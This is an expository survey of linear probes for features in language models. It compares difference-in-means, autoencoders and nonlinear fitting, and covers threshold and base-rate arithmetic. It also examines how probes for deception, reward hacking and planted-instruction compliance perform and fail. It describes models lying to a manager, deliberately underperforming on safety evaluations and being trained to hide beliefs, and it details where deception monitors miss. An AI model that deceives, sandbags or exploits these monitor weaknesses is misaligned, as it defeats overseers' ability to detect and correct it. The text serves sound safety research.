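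The probe vector w is the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector along which their variance is greatest. This method makes almost no use of labels, though someone still has to decide whether w or −w points toward the feature being present.

The method assumes that the feature is the largest source of variation between the paired texts. This is false in the two-entry example, where the noise is largest along (1, 1). The first principal component of random pairs (before the scaling) is about (1, 0.87), which gives a separation of only 0.55. Pairs of texts that differ only in the feature work better, because subtraction removes most of what they share.

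### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives thousands or millions of directions at once, without labels. It is a small network with one hidden layer that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For each hidden unit j it computes

cⱼ = σ(eⱼ·h + bⱼ)

and it then reconstructs the activation as

ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

usually with a constant vector added. The function σ sets low scores to zero. In one common design, JumpReLU, it returns the score unchanged above a threshold learned for each unit and zero below it. Each unit is thus a ready-made inner-product test, with the encoder vector e as its probe vector and the decoder vector d as its representation vector.

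Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the units at zero. They forced each unit's encoder and decoder vectors to be the same because they expected the direction that detects a feature to resemble the one that defines it. Many later autoencoders learn the two vectors separately. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the decoder vector as the feature's direction, arguing that a vector fitted for detection can also reflect things other than the feature.

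Training an autoencoder takes many activations, but they are easy to collect from ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million for one of theirs. The method assumes that few features are active at once and that each has a single direction. The second assumption fails for weekdays and months, which are represented as circles.

The units come without names, so researchers commonly show a language model some texts on which a unit is active and ask it to describe the unit. The language model then uses only that description to predict the unit's activity on other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity measures how good the description is. For the first five units in one of their autoencoders, Cunningham and colleagues report correlations from −0.11 to 0.57, including 0.19 for the description "Legal terms and court case references".

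### Directions from the output vocabulary

The model's output vectors supply probe vectors with no activations at all, such as the earlier difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". Averaging differences of this kind over many word pairs,

w = average of (u_female − u_male)

gives a direction for the concept the pairs have in common. This takes only a list of words, and it assumes that the feature affects which word comes next. There is no obvious pair of words for "this answer is deceptive", and in middle layers the activation still has many transformations ahead of it.

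The vocabulary can also help interpret a direction found in some other way. Cunningham and colleagues removed one autoencoder direction from the activations and recorded how the model's predictions changed. The direction was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as in "let's".

### The examples define the feature

Every method that uses labels detects whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives. In the difference-in-means formula, any feature with a nonzero Δz contributes to the direction. Suppose 60% of the French training texts are about France, but 10% of the others are. With the representation vectors of the earlier example, difference-in-means gives a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.3, 0.4). A French text on another subject now scores 1.3 and an English text about France scores 1.1, or 85% as much, compared with 60% before. More training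 texts with the same mixture would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

The choice of negative texts affects the direction as much as the choice of positive texts. If French, English, Spanish and German have perpendicular representation vectors of length one, and the negatives are all English, the direction for French is a_French − a_English. French texts then score 1, English texts −1 and Spanish texts 0. Since 0 is halfway between the French and English scores, the test does not clearly classify Spanish texts. If the negatives are instead half English and half Spanish, both languages score −0.5. German, which was in neither set, still scores 0, but this is now below the halfway point of 0.25.

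Researchers looking for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 had to distinguish truth from the association between names. "Beijing is in China" is true, but the two names are also associated, so a direction built from such statements may track the association instead of the truth. "Beijing is not in China" keeps the association but is false, so adding negated statements helps separate the two. Training on statements together with their negations produced directions that worked better on other data, mainly on other negated statements.

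The direction found also depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but the two lined up in the 70-billion-parameter version. The same examples can therefore yield a direction for a superficial property in one model and for something closer to truth in another.

### A comparison on 500 concepts

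AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is the largest direct comparison of these constructions. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published descriptions of autoencoder units.

The methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The Gemma model under test wrote the negatives by answering other instructions normally. The evaluation used about 72 further examples per concept and also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as a description of a river bank when the concept is about financial banks.

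| Method | Mean AUROC | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.924 | 0.911 |
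| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.934 | 0.950 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.809 |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.755 |
| First principal component of positives | 0.652 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.714 | 0.712 |

A supervised steering vector is trained so that adding it to the activations makes the positive answers more probable. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering. The differences among the top three methods are not statistically significant.

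Difference-in-means probably did well for two reasons. With only 144 examples for thousands of entries, an average is much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. Also, the negatives are answers to randomly chosen instructions, so most unrelated features have a small Δz. The two methods based on principal components had the same activations but hardly used the labels, and the concept was seldom what varied most in the texts.

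The word-count baseline reaches 0.914 without using any activations, which calls for some caution about all of these scores. It is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs. Difference-in-means ranks about a third fewer pairs wrongly than this baseline, a real but modest improvement. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training positives but not the training negatives, so any direction built from them may partly detect its style. The hard negatives limit how much style alone could raise a score, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

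The autoencoders scored poorly mostly because the wrong unit was used as the detector. In the standard setting, Wu and colleagues chose the unit by its published description, and they acknowledge that these descriptions tend to favour individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used the 144 training examples to choose the unit instead, the mean AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use an autoencoder trained on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. This mismatch cannot be the main explanation, because the scores were no better for the 9B model, which did not have it.

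### Replies on behalf of autoencoders

Several later papers defend autoencoders by choosing their units more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates units that mainly respond to the input from units that mainly affect the output, and argues that earlier comparisons steered with the wrong kind. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from data. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B, recorded the share of each post's tokens on which each unit was active, and matched units to the tags users had given the posts. With these labels, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting the model.

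These two replies concern steering, so they do not overturn the detection results. *Steering LLMs?* bears on detection indirectly, because its matching procedure treats each unit as a linear probe and finds labels that remain accurate when the unit is switched on. Developers have adopted similar methods. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) finds its units by comparing their activity on positive and negative examples. This requires labelled examples, so it gives up the main advantage autoencoders had over difference-in-means.

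*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a different unsupervised method, which divides activation space into regions and uses one region as the detector for each concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the best autoencoder unit, and took about a thousandth as many tokens to build. This method also used labelled training examples to choose the region for each concept. Difference-in-means scored slightly higher at that layer, with an AUROC of 0.946.

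Choosing one unit out of thousands can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core parts of some autoencoders at their random starting values and trained only the rest. The best unit for a concept in these autoencoders was about as accurate as the best unit in a fully trained one. A high score for the best unit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned the model's own features.

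*Position* (2025) defends autoencoders differently, arguing that they are for discovering concepts nobody has thought to specify. It concedes that they did not beat classifiers fitted directly to the activations on 113 text classification tasks. Shi and colleagues report that this remained true on average when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, even though a ready-made set of concepts might have been expected to help in those conditions. Supervised directions are currently the better choice for a feature that someone can name and give examples of, but autoencoders may still help suggest which features to test for.

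### Nonlinear fitting and several layers

A nonlinear model can also produce a linear direction. The recursive feature machine, which researchers applied to language models in 2025, works as follows:

1. Fit a flexible nonlinear predictor f of the label from the activations at one layer.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient g, the direction in which a small change in h raises f fastest.
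3. Average the matrices ggᵀ over the training set to get a matrix M, which is large along directions that matter to the prediction.
4. Refit the predictor with M as its measure of distance between activations, and repeat.
5. Take the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue as the feature direction.

To combine layers, the researchers computed scores along the learned directions at every layer and fitted a second model to these scores. If the second model is a linear regression, the whole procedure is still an inner product with the concatenated activations of all layers.

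The test data were harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic chat messages (ToxicChat) and dishonest answers (TruthGen). The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that have the feature with the share of cases with the feature that the test flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, layers combined linearly | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.905 |
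| Linear regression, layers combined linearly | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| LAT, best layer | 0.595 | 0.324 | 0.884 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

At a single layer, nonlinear fitting helped greatly on AgentHarm, hurt on ToxicChat and made almost no difference on TruthGen. With the layers combined, ordinary linear regression came close to nonlinear fitting on AgentHarm and did slightly better on ToxicChat and TruthGen. Much of the benefit seems to come from using several layers. The clearest result is that nearly all the fitted directions beat asking a model, including GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was given only the text and no training examples from these datasets.

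### Whether different constructions agree

Two good methods can give different directions for the same feature. In the correlated-noise example, difference-in-means gives (1, 0) and the corrected direction is (1, −0.9). The first correctly estimates the representation vector and the second is the best probe vector, but their cosine similarity is 0.74. In thousands of dimensions, the angle between the two directions can be much larger.

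Comparisons have found little agreement between directions derived from labelled examples and those learned by autoencoders. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) searched one layer of GPT-2-small for autoencoder units matching 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and glassblowing. Only 7 concepts had a unit whose direction reached a cosine of 0.5 with the probe direction, and one of those units never activated on its concept.

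Noise in the labelled directions could account for part of this, because each concept had only 8 positive and 8 negative prompts. An activation in GPT-2-small has 768 entries. If each entry had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a difference-in-means from so few prompts would have a random error about 14 units long. The true difference would have to be at least 8 units long for the estimate to reach a cosine of 0.5 even with the true direction.

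*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics. It used four methods of making steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Shukla decomposed each vector into autoencoder features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4% of the concepts, which is not significantly better than chance. Vectors computed by a formula appeared to line up with some autoencoder features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, and they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

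The steering vectors may not represent their concepts at all. The formatting result gives this some support, because a difference between texts by GPT-4o-mini and texts by Gemma would naturally include formatting. But the test also relies on each autoencoder feature having the right label, and experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that many automatic labels are poor. A mismatch may therefore reflect a fault in the vector, in the label or in the directions the autoencoder learned.

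A more basic reason not to expect one answer is that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector, as *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves. In its experiments, vectors altered by a perpendicular component kept 95–100% of their effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) similarly found that refusal vectors from different methods worked through interchangeable parts of the model when applied at the same layer. They could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the entries that mattered.

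Both results concern steering, and a vector that steers well may not detect well. For detection, comparing two directions by their scores on the same texts is more informative than comparing them by their cosine. In the correlated-noise example, the cosine between the directions is 0.74, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.44 among texts with the same label. The two tests would often give different results for the same text, and labelled examples would show which was right more often.

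## Thresholds, error rates and rare features

A probe vector gives every text a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as the feature being present. The scores of texts with the feature almost always overlap with those of texts without it, so any threshold produces some errors.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

We can picture the scores of texts without the feature as one bell curve, and the scores of texts with it as another, further to the right. The false positive rate is the share of the area under the left curve at scores above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of the area under the right curve at scores below it. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

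AUROC measures the overlap without requiring a threshold. It takes every threshold into account, including many that no monitor would use, so tests with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the threshold someone picks. In the invented examples below, all the score distributions are normal, and scores without the feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score with the feature | Standard deviation | AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
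|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 45% | 7% |
| 2.00 | 1 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3.16 | 2 | 0.92 | 78% | 66% |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme example. A probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a document the agent had just read. Gao ran each case ten times. Across individual attempts the AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold had to stay above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case.

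Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. A monitor that checks every turn of a conversation therefore needs a much lower false positive rate per turn than its operator can accept per conversation.

Establishing a low false positive rate also takes many examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent texts without the feature. The chance that more than 5% of all such texts would score above it is 0.95^m, which falls below 5% only when m reaches 59. For a false positive rate of 1%, m must be at least 299. Gao set no threshold in one experiment, despite an AUROC of 0.874, because it had only 23 independent negatives. Even with enough examples, the false positive rate holds only for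 texts like those used to set the threshold. In the agent experiment, a threshold intended to give a 10% false positive rate gave 18.7% on the test cases.

A threshold also applies only to the test it was set for. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that logistic regression scores are centred near zero while difference-in-means scores are not, so a threshold for one cannot be reused for the other.

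### A probe for deception

The best-known inner-product test for an unwanted feature comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They used simple facts as training texts and presented each one twice, once after instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructing it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

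The model's answer was the same in both cases, and the researchers left out its last five tokens. An answer cut off at "The blue whale is the…" could still have a true or false ending, so the only systematic difference between the two activations is the instruction. The researchers hoped that this difference would capture an intention to deceive. To score a new answer, they averaged the scores of its tokens.

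They tested the probe on very different material. In one scenario the model plays a trading bot that has traded on inside information and must report to its manager. In another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. A role-playing set has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, summarise the probe's AUROCs as above 0.96. The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

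Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that their threshold was unstable and small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the detection rate. Natarajan and colleagues added that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and that averaging over tokens caused some of the errors.

The threshold was a bigger problem than the warning suggested. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, but the test compares that threshold with the average score of a whole response. When the researchers set the threshold from response averages instead, detection on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%. Short replies may explain the drop, because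 they contribute few token scores but count as much as long replies when the threshold is set from response averages. The correction doesn't change any scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

### How the deception probe fared in later tests

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the model was told to lie, and the lowest was 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained a usable signal, and the general-purpose probe missed much of it.

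One reason is that the training contrast may capture the instruction instead of the deception. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models factual questions both as a normal assistant and while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probe from Apollo Research separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862, but the characters' system prompts alone were enough to distinguish them. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

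In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, and it appeared to measure disobedience. Other published probes had the same weakness. The researchers then trained a probe on elementary facts, including examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Its AUROC was 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the formatting test. They had designed its training data to remove these confusions, so others may remain.

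Lies instructed by a prompt may also differ from lies that a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They tested detectors only on answers where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. The Apollo-style probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies prompted in the same base models to 0.75 on the trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A test that catches 5% of lies with 1% false positives scores 0.52, as does one that catches 95% of lies with 91% false positives. The probe's scores still carried some information about lying, but little of it remained after applying the threshold set on ordinary chat.

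All of these error rates depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether models in role-playing scenarios are deceiving anyone. The trading bot, for example, may be following what it takes to be an instruction to play a dishonest character. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

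More ordinary labelling mistakes can also distort measured error rates. One popular dataset includes answers that models supposedly falsified to avoid causing harm. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues disputed 34% of its "lying" labels and 13% of its "honest" ones. If the check is right, a perfect detector scored against these labels would appear to catch only 66% of lies and have a 13% false positive rate.

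### Why most alarms for a rare feature are false

Suppose one text in 10,000 has the feature. A probe detects 97% of these texts and has a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million texts, the expected counts are as follows.

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 97 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after a second check | 96 | 10 |

Only 97 of the 10,096 alarms are true, or about 1%. In general, if a share π of the texts has the feature, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

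πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because about 99% of the alarms would still be false even if the probe caught all 100 texts. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% while keeping the same detection rate would make 49% of the alarms true, but showing that a threshold meets that rate takes about 30,000 independent texts without the feature.

A second check is usually more practical. If it confirms 99% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones, as in the last row of the table, about 91% of the remaining alarms are true. The check can be slow and expensive because it runs on only about 10,000 texts instead of a million. However, the texts that the probe wrongly flagged may also be hard for the second check. If it confirms 5% of these, 500 false alarms remain and only 16% of the remaining alarms are true. The second check also cannot recover the three texts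 that the probe missed.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of texts with the feature. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%. At that rate, 89% of the alarms from the same probe would be true. Even so, none of the models the benchmark tested as monitors balanced missed cases and false alarms well enough for reliable use.

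Some unwanted features may be fairly common. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Training rewards this, so a model that discovers a hack may use it often. If it does so in 10% of its answers, about 92% of the alarms from the same probe would be true.

Bergen and colleagues (2026) trained difference-in-means probes for reward hacking on synthetic examples, then tested them on evaluation environments not used in training. Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the probes transferred to these environments. Success there is better evidence than success on more synthetic examples, which could share the training examples' wording or format.

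*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data where 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained their monitor, which combines autoencoder features with a classifier, only on activations from the 0% and 100% models. They then tested it on the models in between to see whether it still worked when reward hacking was mixed with normal answers, and compared it with GPT-4o's judgements of the written answers.

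### Baselines for a detection claim

An AUROC of 0.9 is hard to interpret without a simpler method to compare it with. The weakest baseline is a random direction. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries with equal, independent noise, and the average activations with and without the feature are 10 standard deviations apart. A random direction typically picks up 1/64 of that distance, for an AUROC of about 0.54 or 0.46, depending on its sign. The best of 1,000 random directions would reach about 0.64. In real activations, the noise differs greatly between directions, so researchers have to measure this baseline.

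Another baseline measures how well the probe can learn meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

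| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The neural network's high accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network was almost as accurate on meaningless labels. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe also memorised a great deal. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

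Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word such as "love" can change its part of speech, whereas a word in the control task always keeps the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's own ability to memorise.

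The control works best when it preserves the shortcut researchers are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have predicted success just from an activation's position in the text. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

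A probe for a feature of text should also beat a classifier that uses only the words. Word counts did nearly as well as the best probes on AxBench. Tsatsos tried a harder comparison with the XSTest prompts, where alarming words appear in both safe requests (how to kill a Python process) and unsafe ones (how to kill a person). Probes in four models beat the best text-only classifier on these prompts by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a separate set of prompts, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

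A small gain in AUROC can come with a much higher detection rate at a strict threshold. In Gao's test on high-stakes conversations, a word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.940, and one that combined words and activations had 0.957. With thresholds meant to allow a false positive rate of at most 5%, the first detected 38% of the high-stakes cases and the second detected 64%. Both had actual false positive rates below 1% because the threshold rule was cautious.

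*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares probes that warn of degenerate responses with a baseline even simpler than word counts, a rule that uses only the response's length. Every method had a high AUROC, and the length rule had the highest in two of the models.

The remaining alternative is to have another model read the conversation and judge whether the first model was lying. Cooney and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 Pro, which also read any written reasoning. For GLM-5.1, a model that reasons in writing, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, against 0.91 for the Apollo-style probe. The probe has the clearest advantage when the text contains little evidence of lying. For Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason in writing, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, against 0.53 for the judge. On the models trained to hide something, the judge reached 0.82, but this figure overstates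 its accuracy because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

Asking the suspected model directly takes even less effort, but the answers can be unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B reported hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

### Choosing the best of many tests

Researchers often try a test at every layer, or with every unit of an autoencoder, and report the best result. Some of these tests will look good by luck. With 25 test texts that have the feature and 25 that do not, the AUROC of a useless test varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The best of 80 independent useless tests would have an AUROC of about 0.70, and the best of 16,000 would exceed 0.8. With 250 texts of each kind, these best scores fall to about 0.56 and 0.60. Neighbouring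 layers give similar scores, so luck raises the best score from 80 layers less than it raises the best score from 80 independent tests.

The usual remedy is to choose settings such as the layer on one set of examples and measure on another. Tsatsos chose layers using only the training prompts, but in one model the chosen layer still varied from 27 to 45 depending on which prompts were left out. Von Klinski and colleagues had an automatic rule that would have picked layer 4 for the Apollo Research probe, but they used layer 22 because it did best on a separate role-playing dataset.

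Natarajan and colleagues show how much it can matter how a probe is selected. They trained probes with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The single probe that did best on held-out validation examples raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. When they instead chose the best probe for each dataset using the test results, the average rose to 0.797.

Luck explains only part of the larger gain. When the researchers split each dataset in half and chose the best of 16 probes on one half, the same probe came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Different kinds of deception seem to need different probes. But someone monitoring a deployed model has no test results for choosing a probe, so they would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

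## What a high score shows

Suppose a deception probe with low measured error rates gives a model's answer a score far above the threshold. Someone could draw three conclusions from this, each stronger than the last:

1. The activation contains information about whether the answer is deceptive.
2. The score follows deception itself, and not a correlate, which is a different property that went with deception in the training data.
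3. The model uses this information when it produces the answer.

Accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind directly supports only the conclusion about information. The other two need evidence of their own.

### Information in the activation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical account of what goes on inside these systems, defines information as mutual information:

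I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how unpredictable X is. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows Y. If half of all texts have a feature, its entropy is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time, with false positives and false negatives equally common, reduces this to 0.47 bits, so it supplies 0.53 bits. The probe's score depends only on the activation, so the activation must carry at least that much information about the feature.

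The weakest premise here is that the test examples are new to the probe. If they share words with the training examples, a probe can score well by memorising, as probes for random tags did in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

Even when the premise holds, a high score shows only that the model could use the information, not that it does. The text usually contained the information before the model read it, and the probe shows that an inner product is enough to extract it from the activations. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, and if a small linear probe can extract some information, the later layers of a large network could extract it too.

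### Truth probes and negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran a well-known test of whether probes follow the intended feature. They used sets of true and false statements on seven subjects, such as animals, companies and scientific facts, most of them from an earlier study that had reported impressive results with truth probes. They ran the statements through LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and trained probes on the activations at the last word. They trained each probe on six subjects, tested it on the seventh, and kept the best of ten.

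They then negated some of the test statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated scientific facts, broader training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
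| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, broader training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

For the broader training, Levinstein and Herrmann added the unnegated versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other subject. This training covered both the tested facts and several hundred examples of negation, but the probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

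The accuracies below 50% are the most informative, because a badly placed threshold could lower a truth probe's accuracy to about 50%, but not to 37%. The probes that scored below 50% must have measured something that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences and negatively in negated ones.

One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the text. Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it in *The Geometry of Truth*, the source of the earlier LLaMA-2 examples. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. For statements translating Spanish words and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

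Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were neural networks with three hidden layers, so their figures don't transfer directly to inner-product tests, but their general argument does. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed would score just as well on them as one that detected truth. Adding more statements of the same kind would not help. Controversial statements could separate the two properties, but nobody can label them reliably. The weakest premise of the second conclusion is therefore that no other property fits the labels equally well.

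Doing without labels does not solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search looks, without labels, for a direction that gives confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, accuracy was 50–57%, because most of the probes had learned to recognise negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. Consistency cannot single out truth even in principle, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not, also equals one.

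### Replies to the negation test

Marks and Tegmark replied with more varied training data and larger models. They trained probes on number comparisons, both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the probes were over 95% accurate with all three fitting methods. Number comparisons and translations have little in common besides being true or false, so few superficial correlates could explain this result.

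Marks and Tegmark also tested directly whether their truth probes were only detecting how probable the text was. They trained other probes on 10,000 passages that make no factual claim, each ending with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on statements where truth and probability go together but worse than chance on some where they conflict. The model therefore represents something relevant to truth beyond the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark concede that this something could still be "commonly believed" or "verifiable", since all of their statements were simple and uncontroversial.

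Later work has examined when a truth direction still works on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalize better in larger models. Success also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the model.

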